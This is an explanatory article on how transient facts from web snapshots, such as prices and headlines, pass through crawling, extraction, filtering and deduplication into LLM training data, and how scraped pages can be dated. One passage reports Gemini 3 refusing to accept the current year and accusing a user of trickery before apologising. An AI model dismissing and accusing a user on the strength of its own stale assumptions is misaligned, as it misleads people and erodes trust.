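# Outdated web snapshots in training data and language models' confusion about the present

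## Facts that expire and the dates attached to them

A web snapshot is a copy of a web page stored at a particular moment. Companies train large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, on enormous numbers of these snapshots. The snapshots include transient facts, which are true only for a short time, such as a price, a chart position, or the morning's top headline. These facts have often expired by the time a model outputs them, and the training text usually omits the snapshot's date, so nothing in it marks them as old. Temporal misalignment is the mismatch between the period a model's data or answers come from and the period in which people use the model.

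Transient facts are most concentrated on aggregator pages, such as price tables, rankings and news feeds, which collect changing items from other sources. Suppose a comparison site gathers dealers' offers for an electric van and shows "Price today: $41,200" at the top of the page. In March 2024 a crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, saves a copy, which enters a training corpus in 2025. When somebody asks the finished model in October 2026 what the van costs, it outputs the March 2024 price of $41,200.

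### From the page to the answer

*Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) outlines how developers now build language models. They pretrain a model on text scraped from the internet, continue training it on a smaller body of better material, and then turn it into an assistant.

In pretraining, software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimise the sum of −log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁; θ) over all tokens xᵢ in the corpus. Training on the van page raises the probability of "41,200" after "Price today: $". The sum has no term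 for time, so training would treat a page from 2016 the same way.

Training on one page changes the weights very little, so the price probably couldn't be recovered from the model if the corpus held only a single copy of the van page. But the same price tends to appear on many sites. Suppose ten pages in the corpus list the van's price, seven as $41,200 and three as a later price of $38,900. The training loss is then lowest when the model gives the old price a probability of 0.7 and the new one 0.3. These probabilities would be the same if $38,900 were the older price.

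Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, call this effect averaging. Their example is LeBron James, who plays for the Cavaliers in some web pages and for the Lakers in others. They trained versions of T5, a Google language model, on news from 2010 to 2018. The version trained on all the years together, without dates, did better on long-lasting facts, while versions trained on a single year each did better on facts that hold for less than five years. The test worked in whole years, so it is only indirect evidence about a price that lasts a week, though it's hard to see why a model would handle such a price better.

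Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations and on feedback about its answers until it behaves like an assistant. After that, its weights stay fixed while the world changes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) says that the model's training data ends in June 2026, that the model was released on 1 September 2026, and that it will be retired no earlier than 1 September 2027. By the time it is retired, its newest training data will therefore be at least fourteen months old. Developers could keep training a released model on new text, but they rarely do because, according to *LLMLagBench* (2025), this can be impractical for large models and can impair what the model learned before.

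How much accuracy a model loses to outdated facts depends on the questions. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) used a set of questions in which 48% of the answers had changed between 2018 and 2021. A T5 system trained on the 2018 answers scored 36.0% when graded against the 2018 answers and 17.4% when graded against the 2021 answers.

### Five dates for one price

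Somebody who wants to know whether $41,200 is still right has to keep several dates apart. In the invented case they look like this:

| Date | For the van page | In the plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date: when the page first appeared | 6 September 2021 | Absent; it stood in the page's code |
| Crawl date: when the crawler downloaded it | 14 March 2024 | Absent; the crawler keeps it in a separate record |
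| Valid period: the span during which the price held | 12 to 19 March 2024 | Absent; nobody wrote it down |
| Reported cutoff: the end of the model's training data, according to its developer | June 2025 | Absent; it lay in the future |
| Question date: when the user asks | 6 October 2026 | Absent; it lay in the future |

So the line "Price today: $41,200" reaches the model with none of the five. Many news articles print their date above the text, but in others the date may appear only in the web address or in the HTML, the code that tells a browser how to lay out the page. Dhingra and colleagues took the dates of their news articles from those two places. Text extraction, which keeps only a page's words, normally discards both.

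Even if the van page's publication date had survived, it would not date the price correctly. The site published the page in 2021 and has overwritten the price ever since, so a reader who relied on that date would place the price two and a half years too early. The crawl date is much more accurate, because the price was current when the crawler copied the page.

Ideally, each fact would come with its valid period, and researchers build their tests around this period. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) give each question a list of triples (a, tₛ, tₑ), where the answer a is correct only if someone asks between the start tₛ and the end tₑ. For the van, one triple is ($41,200, 12 March 2024, 19 March 2024). Other triples cover earlier and later periods, and the same question asked a week later has a different correct answer.

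Zhang and Choi suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a system should lower its confidence in an answer when the time from the model's training date to the question date is longer than the fact's duration, meaning how long the fact stays true. For the van, the gap is about fifteen months and the duration is one week, so the rule correctly calls for lower confidence. But it understates how outdated the price is, because Zhang and Choi date a model by the latest document in its training data, and the price was already fifteen months old at that point.

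Developers use the word "cutoff" for two different dates. Anthropic's page on Claude Fable 5.1 distinguishes a "training data cutoff" from a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. The page gives February 2025 as the reliable cutoff for Claude Haiku 4.5, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says the same model's training data ends in July 2025. A reader who sees one of these dates without its label could therefore misjudge the other cutoff by five months. In a plain-text copy of Anthropic's *Models overview*, "Jun 2026" appears four times in a row, once for each current model, without the labels that explain the date in the live table.

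Many models have no published knowledge cutoff. In *How stale is your AI?*, the developer Jozefiak (2026) listed 20 current models in September 2026 and found a published cutoff for ten. One of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, came out in February 2026 with a cutoff of January 2025, so its knowledge was already about a year old at release.

### Words that borrow their date

"Today" refers to whichever day someone says or writes it. Linguists call such words deictic. "Current", "latest", "now" and "last week" work the same way, and so does the plain present tense. The sentence "the van costs $41,200" contains no time word but goes out of date just as fast.

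The site's server fills in the figure when the page loads, so "today" means the day the visitor is reading. Visitors already know that date, so the site's owner has no reason to print it. A copy of the page can be read on a later day, when it still says "today" but its text doesn't include the date that word referred to.

News text has a milder version of the problem. A reporter who writes "on the 14th" relies on the reader to supply the month. *Reproducing Omitted Temporal Expressions in Japanese News for Retrieval-Augmented Applications* (2026) describes a program that completes such expressions, mainly by referring to the article's publication date. Without that date, "the 14th" could belong to any month of any year.

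Sometimes an approximate date is enough. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) works with complete copies of Wikipedia from different years and assumes that "last week" in a copy from 2020 refers to 2020. The method doesn't need dates for single documents, which are often missing, noisy or inconsistent. Knowing the year is precise enough for a fact like who heads a government, but not for the price of the van, which may change perhaps fifty times in a year.

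An easy way to keep a transient fact from expiring is to state its date in the same sentence, though aggregator pages have no need to do this. "On 14 March 2024 the cheapest offer for the van was $41,200" will still be true in 2040. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) distinguishes a document's timestamp from the times mentioned in its text. The sentence about the van would remain true without a timestamp because it includes the date.

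### Three ways to be out of date

If the model answers $41,200 in October 2026, the answer alone does not reveal what went wrong.

The model may lack the newer fact. If dealers cut the price in August 2025, no document before the June cutoff can contain the cut. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 2, with training data to September 2022, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when Josh Shapiro held the office. The paper separates this error from invention, in which the model names someone who never held the position. Both kinds of answer are equally fluent, but the distinction matters to a user because an outdated answer is a real fact about an earlier date, while an invented one is useless.

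In another example, Llama 2 was asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 and answered Thomas Tuchel. The correct answer, Luis Enrique, became coach after the model's training cutoff. But Tuchel had left in December 2020, well before the cutoff, so missing data can't fully explain the error.

That points to a different failure, in which the model can produce both the old and new answers but gives the old one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a case where the model assigns the old answer a higher probability than the new one when the question has no date, but does the reverse when a date is added, as in "As of 2024, who was…". The study tested four base models on 8,746 changes of office-holder and counted only cases where the model could demonstrably produce the newer name. Between 4% and 10% of those cases showed the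 conflict, depending on the model.

Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, found that assistants people use today often know a fact has changed but don't answer with the new fact alone. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, which moved thousands of addresses into new provinces. At least 20 of the 67 models tested knew about the reform, since they gave the new province alone at least half the time when the question mentioned it. Yet 14 of those 20 did so in at most 11% of their answers when the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date. Opening the question with "as of" and a recent month raised six of the 20 to 100%, but Claude Haiku 5.5 reached only 20%.

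A person who types an old address may be asking about the old map, which could explain why models answer with the old province. Phan and Nguyen checked this by asking about wards under their post-reform names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then mostly put the new province first, so the explanation is plausible for those two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

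Nobody has shown why models favor the old version of a fact. Both Hossain and colleagues and Phan and Nguyen lean toward the obvious guess, that more text contains the old version, but neither team examined training data. The guess may be right even though, as Dhingra and colleagues point out, web crawls hold more recent documents than old ones. If a fact changed shortly before the cutoff, its old value can appear in years of text and its new one in only a few months of text. This would also help explain why a model's effective cutoff, the date its answers match best, can fall well before the reported one. Zhao and colleagues found, for example, that Llama 2 did best against the answers of 2019.

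Finally, a model may be wrong about the current date. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model had pretraining data only through 2024 and at first no internet connection. It refused to accept that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery, then apologised once it had live information. This is one anecdote, but training is a plausible source of the confusion. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that the year a model gives when asked comes from fine-tuning, while the year its verb tenses imply comes from pretraining.

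A model can have the date right and still get the price wrong because it has no figure later than June 2025. If it takes the year to be 2025, however, its latest figure looks current, and there seems to be no reason to check. Checking usually means retrieval, in which software fetches documents when the question is asked and adds them to the model's input. Retrieval only helps if the documents are newer than the model. Zhang and Choi also tested a system that looked up its answers in a store of text as old as its training data. Its accuracy fell from 37.9% to 17.1%, no better than the system without retrieval. Even models with access to search may not use it when they should, and *LLMLagBench* warns that they may fail to recognise that a question depends on time when its wording gives no hint, as in "What does the van cost?"

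An expired fact can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning that it carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. An agent might order the van as well as quote its price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes engineering work that runs for days, and over that time a price that was correct when the agent looked it up could expire before the agent pays.

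## How prices, rankings and headlines in a crawl reach the training text

Corpus builders turn web pages into training text by downloading them, extracting the text from the HTML, filtering it, removing duplicates and mixing the result with other sources. A transient fact can disappear at any of these steps or come through in several conflicting versions.

In the earlier example of the comparison site's page about the electric van, four parts of the page change: a table of dealers' offers under "Price today: $41,200", a ranking of the best-selling vans, a news ticker along the top and a "Latest stories" box at the side. The few paragraphs of review stay the same.

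### Download

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has been copying web pages since 2007 and gives the copies away. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the collection at more than 300 billion pages, growing by 3 to 5 billion a month. Common Crawl releases the pages in snapshots, each named for the period when they were downloaded. CC-MAIN-2024-10, for instance, dates from February and March 2024. The name is too imprecise to date a price that changes every week, but Common Crawl also records the exact time of each download.

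A crawl can miss most of the prices a page shows over a year. *The FineWeb Datasets*, by Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, describes FineWeb, an open corpus that draws on 96 web snapshots from 2013 to 2024, or about nine a year. If a van's price changes fifty times a year, the crawler misses at least four-fifths of the prices, even if it visits the page for every snapshot.

Common Crawl favors well-connected sites. Ostendorff (2026) explains in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* that it chooses what to fetch mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a site from the rest of the web. Big shops and news portals presumably score well, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* lists ebay.com among the crawl's most frequent sites in December 2025.

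The crawler saves the HTML that the site's server sends. Some sites send an almost empty page and use a script in the visitor's browser to fetch the changing parts. Tickers often work this way, so the saved copy may contain the words "Price today" without a price.

### Text extraction

Common Crawl offers each page as raw HTML and as plain text, in files called WET. Penedo and colleagues found that the WET text kept too many menus and too much boilerplate, the material a site repeats around its real content. Three other open corpora, C4, RedPajama and Dolma, used WET text, so tables, rankings, tickers and boxes can all reach the filters.

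Other builders run the HTML through an extractor, a program that tries to keep the main content and discard the rest. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compares three. Resiliparse applies fast, simple rules to the HTML tags. Trafilatura has more elaborate rules and can fall back on other extractors. JusText classifies each block of text by features such as its length, its share of links and how many common words it contains, so it tends to reject anything that doesn't read like full sentences.

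To see how much this matters for tables, the team selected Common Crawl pages with data tables and extracted them in all three ways. They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on 20% table pages and 80% general web text, and tested them on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about tables from Wikipedia.

| Extractor | Open corpus that uses it | What happens to a table | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
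| Resiliparse | DCLM | Keeps the cells, separated by spaces; sometimes merges columns | 11.9 |
| Trafilatura | FineWeb, RefinedWeb | Converts it to a Markdown table; sometimes loses the cells' contents | 3.7 |
| JusText | Nemotron-CC | Generally removes it | 1.6 |

A model trained without the table pages scored 1.1, so jusText's output was almost useless for this purpose. jusText deleted both tables of figures from one of the team's sample pages, a mutual fund profile, while the other two extractors kept them in different formats.

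These scores are only indirect evidence about price tables, which the team filtered out. It trained a classifier to reject product listings and weather forecasts, among other things, and to prefer tables like those on Wikipedia and government sites. Price tables use the same HTML, so the extractors probably treat them in much the same way.

Foley (2026), in *WCXB*, tested extractors on commercial pages as well as articles. The benchmark has 2,008 pages of seven types, each with a reference version of its main content. Foley scored the extractors by F1, which combines the share of extracted words that belong to the main content with the share of the main content that the extractor found, and has a maximum of 1. On the larger part of the benchmark, which has 1,497 pages, trafilatura scored 0.92 on articles but only 0.56 on product pages, 0.55 on listings and 0.52 on product grids. Resiliparse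 scored 0.87 on articles and about 0.6 on each of the other three types.

Product pages are difficult to extract partly because many shops put product details in JSON-LD, a block of machine-readable data in the page's code that visitors don't see. Extractors that read only the visible page miss it. Structured prices are still common in the raw crawl. *WebMall* (2025) took its product offers from the October 2024 snapshot, in which thousands of shops had marked up their offers with a standard vocabulary. Plain-text extraction would normally discard this markup.

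The ticker and the "Latest stories" box are boilerplate on the van page, and the two extractors differ more here. Foley listed short pieces of boilerplate that should not appear in the output. Trafilatura kept 6.6% of them and resiliparse kept 22.8%. A builder who picks resiliparse because it handles tables better will therefore also get more stray headlines. On the front page of a news site, the latest stories are the main content, but an extractor may keep only one of them.

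### Quality filters

C4, the corpus on which Google trained T5, has the harshest rule for lists and tables. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes how its builders started from the April 2019 snapshot and deleted every line that did not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, as well as lines of fewer than three words. The punctuation rule removes "Price today: $41,200", the rows of the table, the ranking and most headlines. A headline that is a question would pass, as would the sentence "The van now costs $41,200." in the review, because the rule checks only how a line ends, regardless of how long its content stays true.

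Penedo and colleagues tried the same rule for FineWeb. It gave the biggest improvement of any single C4 filter on one of their tests, but it deleted about 30% of the text, so they replaced it with rules that keep or drop whole pages. FineWeb drops a page if any of these is true:

- At most 12% of its lines end in punctuation.
- At least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.
- At least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines.

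Suppose extracting the van page yields 30 short entries from the table and the ranking and 10 sentences, each on its own line. Three-quarters of the lines are short, so FineWeb drops the page. If the review had 20 more sentences, only half the lines would be short, and FineWeb would keep the whole page, including the prices. These rules are therefore much more likely to remove a bare price list than a price table inside a long article.

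Many dataset builders add a classifier that scores each page for quality. FineWeb-Edu keeps only the FineWeb pages with educational value, which reduces the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. It favors topics such as education and history and contains relatively less about finance, travel and property. The filter probably removes a large majority of price pages, but the exact share is unknown because Penedo and colleagues counted topics, not page types.

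### Near-duplicates

Crawlers return to the same pages, and sites copy from each other, so a raw corpus contains huge numbers of near-copies. Builders remove them because repeated text wastes training compute and makes models more likely to memorise it. When a page's prices change, whether both the old and new captures stay in the corpus depends on how much two captures must differ to count as separate pages.

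The usual method compares the short word sequences that the pages contain. If A and B are the sets of five-word sequences in two captures, their overlap is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of sequences found in both divided by the number found in either.

A page of 400 words has 396 five-word sequences, assuming that none repeats. Two identical captures share all 396, so J is 1. Changing one number, with the words around it unchanged, alters five sequences. Ten isolated changes therefore alter 50 and leave 346 shared. Each capture also has 50 sequences of its own, which makes 446 distinct sequences in total, so J is 346/446, or 0.78. If the pipeline removes one capture from each pair with a J of at least 0.8, it keeps both of these, with both sets of prices. With only five changed numbers, J is 371/421, or 0.88, and the pipeline removes one capture.

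Numbers in a real price table often stand next to each other, which makes the captures look more alike. Ten changed numbers in a row break only 14 sequences, because most of the broken sequences contain several of the numbers. The overlap is then 382/410, or 0.93, so the two captures will still count as duplicates even if every price in a compact table has changed.

Real pipelines don't have a sharp threshold. Comparing every pair among billions of pages would take too long, so they estimate the overlap with a technique called MinHash. A hash function turns each word sequence into a number, and the smallest number becomes the page's fingerprint. Two pages have the same fingerprint with a probability equal to their overlap, s. FineWeb computes 112 fingerprints per page, each with a different hash function, and divides them into 14 groups of 8. It treats two pages as duplicates if all eight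 fingerprints match in at least one group, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

Penedo and colleagues chose these settings to catch pages that are at least 75% similar. If two pages are exactly 75% similar, the formula gives a 77% chance of catching them.

Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *RedPajama*, used different settings when they tested filters on their corpus RedPajama-V2. They compared sequences of 13 words and sorted the fingerprints into 9 groups of 13. One changed number then breaks up to 13 sequences, so the same edit makes two pages look much less alike. For the van page, the formulas give:

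| Settings | Overlap after ten changes | Chance that one capture goes | Overlap after five changes | Chance that one capture goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp threshold of 0.8, five-word sequences | 0.78 | 0% | 0.88 | 100% |
| FineWeb | 0.78 | 86% | 0.88 | 99.8% |
| RedPajama-V2 tests | 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.71 | 11% |

So FineWeb's deduplication usually removes one capture from the pair that would narrowly survive a threshold of 0.8. At the same overlap, the settings of RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus, would remove one about 94% of the time. With FineWeb's settings, both captures are more likely than not to survive only if they differ by about fifteen or more isolated changes. In the RedPajama-V2 tests, both would nearly always survive ten changes.

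### Which price survives

When two captures count as duplicates, the pipeline keeps only one. Suppose the van page shows $41,200 in March 2024 and $38,900 in October 2024. If the pipeline deletes anything that resembles text it has already kept, it keeps $38,900 when it starts with the newest snapshot and $41,200 when it starts with the oldest.

FineWeb's builders first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, working from newest to oldest. That would have favored recent prices, but it deleted up to 90% of the oldest snapshots, and models trained on the result did little better than models trained on text with all its duplicates. In a snapshot from 2013, the builders found that the remaining 10% was worse than the deleted 90%, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. They therefore removed duplicates only within each snapshot, keeping one copy at random, and this produced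 better models.

As a result, the van page can enter FineWeb once for every snapshot that captured it, each time with a different price and no date in the text. This repetition is common. When FineWeb's builders kept only one document per web address, 71.5% of the tokens disappeared, so the average address had supplied its text about three and a half times. In another experiment, they treated every number as zero when looking for repeated three-line blocks, so that two tables differing only in their prices would match. Both variants made the models worse, and the builders adopted neither.

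RedPajama-V2 also processed snapshots from newest to oldest, but it checked only for exact duplicates. Changing a single digit, even in the ticker, makes two captures different, so versions showing $41,200 and $38,900 both survive unless somebody later removes near-duplicates. Exact duplicates contain the same price, so the order affects only which crawl date is kept. Because the newest date is kept, the evidence that the site already showed that price months earlier is lost.

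In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) removed near-duplicates only within each month, because comparing across months might delete an updated page in which a few key facts had changed but most of the text had not. Their corpus can therefore keep one version of the van page for each month. They also tried comparing newer months with older ones, which keeps the older version, with mixed effects on their tests.

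### Mixing

Finally, the builder decides how much of each kind of text the model will see. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl into 24 topics and 24 formats. For each way of dividing the corpus, they trained 512 very small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture for MMLU, a set of exam questions, and the best one for HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a text. The predicted mixture for MMLU had much more science and technology, while the one for HellaSwag had more about home, hobbies, fashion and beauty.

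The search could raise a category to as much as 6.5 times its original share. A builder who adds more fashion pages to improve a HellaSwag score also adds the old prices on those pages. Neither test has questions about anything that changes from week to week, and nor do the eight benchmarks behind FineWeb's design. A builder who tunes a corpus this way would not notice if it contained more expired facts than before.

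### How common such pages are

Available figures give only a rough idea of how much of a corpus consists of aggregator pages. The closest figure comes from *RexBERT* (2026), which describes a selection of more than 350 billion tokens of commerce-related text from FineFineWeb, a corpus of 4.4 trillion tokens derived from Common Crawl. That is about 8% of the corpus. But the text was selected by subject, and about a third of it came from hobby sites and news, so it must include many articles without prices. It also leaves out whatever the selection's filters removed. The share of price pages could therefore be well above or below 8%.

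Dodge and colleagues ranked the websites in C4 by how much text they supplied. The top 25 include several newspapers and Fool.com, a stock analysis and advice site, but the ranking doesn't separate lasting articles from pages of price quotes and headlines. Tables are plentiful in the raw crawl. *Beyond a Single Extractor* mentions a collection of 219 million HTML tables from a single 2023 snapshot of Common Crawl, though nobody sorted them by how quickly their contents go out of date.

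The labels from Wettig and colleagues could improve on these estimates, since they cover a page's format as well as its topic and the annotated corpus is public. The labels would still need checking, because a list of the tallest mountains and a list of this week's best-selling vans can have the same format.

None of these studies compares a model trained on aggregator pages with an otherwise identical model trained without them, so the claim that such pages cause outdated answers is an inference. It is a reasonable inference because the pages are in the crawl, some of their prices get through the filters without a date, and training makes a model more likely to repeat text it has seen. But the best-documented errors concern governors, football coaches and provinces, and facts about these are common in ordinary articles. Aggregator pages may contribute little to those errors and matter mainly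 for questions about prices and rankings.

A fairly small experiment could settle this. Wettig and colleagues trained their main test models, with a billion weights each, on 29 billion tokens. The experiment could train a similar pair, one with listing and product pages and one without, and test both on the same dated questions about prices. Models this small may have learned too few prices to show a difference, in which case the experiment would need larger models.

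### Dropping, keeping or dating the text

Dropping aggregator pages from the training data altogether would leave a model with fewer expired prices to repeat, but it would also remove information about the past. Someone in 2026 may want to know what the van cost in March 2024, and the saved page may be the only record. Economists and historians need old prices, and so do buyers judging whether today's offer is a bargain. Dropping whole pages also deletes lasting information next to the price, such as the van's load capacity. Some transient facts would still remain, because a sentence like "The van now costs $41,200" can appear in any article.

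The text in the open corpora is mostly left undated, which is the easiest choice. The model learns roughly what an electric van costs, so it can recognise $4,000 as implausible, and it gets practice with tables. But it also learns prices from different years as answers to the same question, and nothing in the text shows which is newest.

Keeping a page's text together with its date preserves the most information. FineWeb already stores every page's crawl date in a separate field, so a dataset builder could copy it into the text. A ten-token date line would add less than 1% to a page of 1,500 tokens, which is about the average in the better-quality part of RedPajama-V2. Models can learn to use these dates only if the training text includes them, and even then they may not.

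Dating crawled text correctly takes extra work because parts of the same page can differ in age. The crawl date suits the price table but not a review written three years earlier. Recent snapshots also contain old copies of Wikipedia articles. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, and some of that text may repeat prices an older model had learned. Treating the parts of a page differently requires an extractor that keeps them separate. In *PACE*, Liu and Srikanth (2026) propose having a language model study a few pages from one publisher and write the settings for an ordinary extraction program, which can then collect tables and metadata from the rest of the site.

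A ticker fragment such as "+1.2%" means nothing without the name of the share, even if its date is known, so dataset builders can safely delete it. For price tables and rankings, however, it would be worth recording the dates of duplicate captures before removing the duplicates. If the crawler found the same page with a price of $41,200 on 12, 14 and 19 March, one copy is enough for training, but the three dates together suggest that the price held for at least a week.

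## Working out when a scraped page was true

Text extraction removes most of a page's dates, so a corpus builder who wants to date the page has to go back to the raw HTML and the crawler's records. The usual procedure is to try several signals in a fixed order and take the first plausible date. From strongest to weakest, they are:

| Signal | What it dates | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Structured metadata (datePublished, dateModified) | First publication or latest edit, according to the site | The site may change the page and leave the date alone |
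| Last-Modified header | The latest change to the server's copy | Usually missing, and often just the time of the download |
| Date in the address or text | Usually publication | It may belong to something else, or give only a year |
| First capture by a web archive | A day by which the address already existed | Many pages have no capture, and others get one months late |
| Crawl date | The latest possible date for everything in the copy | The text may be decades older |

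The crawl date comes last because it is a poor estimate of when someone wrote an article. But it is the only one of the five that reliably sets the latest date the text could have been written. For a price listed on a page, it is usually also the best estimate of when that price was current.

### Metadata

Many sites label their dates in the page's code so that search engines can read them. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, relied on these labels to date 18.8 million news articles. Their benchmark asks models to forecast past events using only the news available at the time, so an article with too early a date could give away the outcome. To find a publication date, their program checks these places in order:

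1. JSON-LD that describes an article
2. Any other JSON-LD on the page
3. The Open Graph tags, which social networks use for link previews
4. Microdata, meaning labels inside the HTML tags
5. The HTML element for times

The dating method looks for a modification date in the first four places, ignores years outside 2010 to 2030, and uses the crawl time if it finds no usable date. In the finished corpus, 58.6% of articles have a date from publication metadata, 28.3% from modification metadata, and 13.1% from the crawl because they had no usable label. The share without a usable label may well be higher for product pages.

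A page's date label can also be wrong. In *ReGKG-2025*, Klimin (2026) rebuilt about two and a half weeks of missing records in GDELT, a database of world news, from archived copies of 281,620 articles. In 2.9% of the records, the archive had captured the page before its stated publication time. Klimin suggests that extraction errors or later changes to the page may be the cause. The true error rate could be higher, because this check can't catch dates that are too early.

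For 15.7% of Klimin's records, the program found a day but no time. Most of these ended up with a time of midnight, which creates a false burst of news at that hour. This hardly matters for a training corpus, but it would matter to someone ordering headlines from the same day.

### The Last-Modified header

A server can send a Last-Modified header with a page to indicate when the page last changed. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, found this header in about 17% of successful downloads. Among 7.4 million pages from September 2023 that had one, 53% gave exactly the crawl time and 70% came within three seconds of it. Thompson attributes this to servers generating the pages when the crawler requested them. On these figures, only about one page in twenty has a header that adds anything to the crawl date.

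Some of the remaining values are off by a whole number of hours, probably because the server reported local time without naming the time zone. Others may be deliberately wrong, since *Carbon Dating The Web* (SalahEldeen and Nelson, 2013) reports that many servers send a recent date so that search engines will keep revisiting them. A dataset builder who still wants the header can get it for one snapshot without downloading the pages, because *Common Crawl URL index for August 2019 with Last-Modified timestamps* lists the values separately.

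### Dates in the address or the text

News sites often put the date in the address, as in "/2017/12/09/". *Focused Crawl of Web Archives to Build Event Collections* (2018) describes a crawler that reads this date first and then checks the page's metadata. The two dates often agree, but Klimin warns against treating this as confirmation, since a date extractor may have taken the date from the address.

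If a page's address and metadata don't give its date, a program can search the visible text. The open-source tool htmldate starts with the labels in the page's header, moves on to HTML elements that usually contain dates, then collects every possible date in the text and picks the most probable. htmldate's *Evaluation* reports that, in a June 2026 test on 1,000 pages, this thorough mode missed almost no dates and about 91% of its answers were right. A faster, more cautious mode was right in about 92% of its answers but missed more dates.

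The test included only pages with a clearly identifiable date, mostly German articles and blogs, so accuracy on a whole crawl is likely to be lower. The thorough mode also returns a guess where the cautious mode returns nothing. For example, it dates the Creative Commons "about" page to 11 August 2017. When the tool finds only a year, it can return 1 January of that year, so an unusually large number of 1 January dates in a corpus is suspect.

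### The first archived copy

To estimate when the text in C4 was written, Dodge and colleagues used the date on which the Internet Archive, a non-profit that stores old versions of web pages, first indexed each address. It had indexed only about 65% of C4's addresses. In a sample of one million, 92% dated from 2011 to 2019, roughly the decade before the April 2019 crawl, and some of the rest were already 10 to 20 years old by then.

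These dates could be too late, because the archive sometimes indexes a page many months after its creation. For transient facts, they are more likely to be too early, because the first capture is evidence of when the address was first in use, not when its current contents were written. The electric van page from the earlier example would get a date in 2021 or soon after, whatever price it showed in 2024.

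Combining several signals still often fails to give a page's exact date. SalahEldeen and Nelson's tool used six sources of evidence, including archives, the Last-Modified header, tweets and links from other pages. Tested on 1,200 pages with known dates, it found a date for 75.9% of them, with 32.78% correct to the day. Those figures are from 2013, and some of the services the tool relied on may no longer exist.

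### The crawl date as a limit

Text can't be newer than the date it was crawled, so a text crawled in 2015 can't be from 2016. Fedorova, Kutuzov and Umarova (2026), in *DHPLT*, relied on this to build historical text collections in 41 languages. They rejected the dates printed on pages as unreliable, partly because a page published in 2024 may contain text from 2001. Crawl dates have the same weakness, since the text may be older than the crawl.

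Even this loose limit is informative when there are enough pages. In the crawls from 2011 to 2015, the words most similar in use to "AI" came from video games. In the 2020 and 2021 crawls they included "chatbots", and in the latest crawls they included "ChatGPT".

The capture date is the latest possible date for the content only in the raw file that the crawler saved. Klimin notes that a replayed archive page can combine HTML from one date with data from another, so a price on it may be newer than the capture date.

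### One page, several dates

Web pages often don't have a single date, though all of this assumes they do. Jatowt, Kawai and Tanaka point out in *Detecting Age of Page Content* that pages often contain objects created at different times. For example, an article from 2016 can have today's share prices along the top and this morning's headlines at the side.

Forecasting research provides the best measurements of how much page dating matters. To test a model quickly, researchers ask it about events whose outcomes are already known and let it search only for pages from before the question opened. They often rely on a search engine's date filter to enforce this limit. If the filter returns a page containing later information, the model may read the answer instead of predicting it.

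In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) audited search engines' date filters using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, 393 on Google and 389 on DuckDuckGo. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, and the team fetched about 100 pages that were supposed to be older than the question. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then scored every page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (the answer itself).

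| Questions with at least one page containing | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Later information on the topic (score 1 or more) | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| At least a weak hint (2 or more) | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Major later information (3 or more) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself (4) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of all the pages contained something from after the cutoff. On Google the share was about 46% for questions from 2021 and 2022 but 27% for those from 2025, presumably because older pages have had more time to change. The scores are fairly reliable. On 134 pages that people also scored, the model's score matched the human one 76% of the time (counting 0 and 1 as the same score), and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

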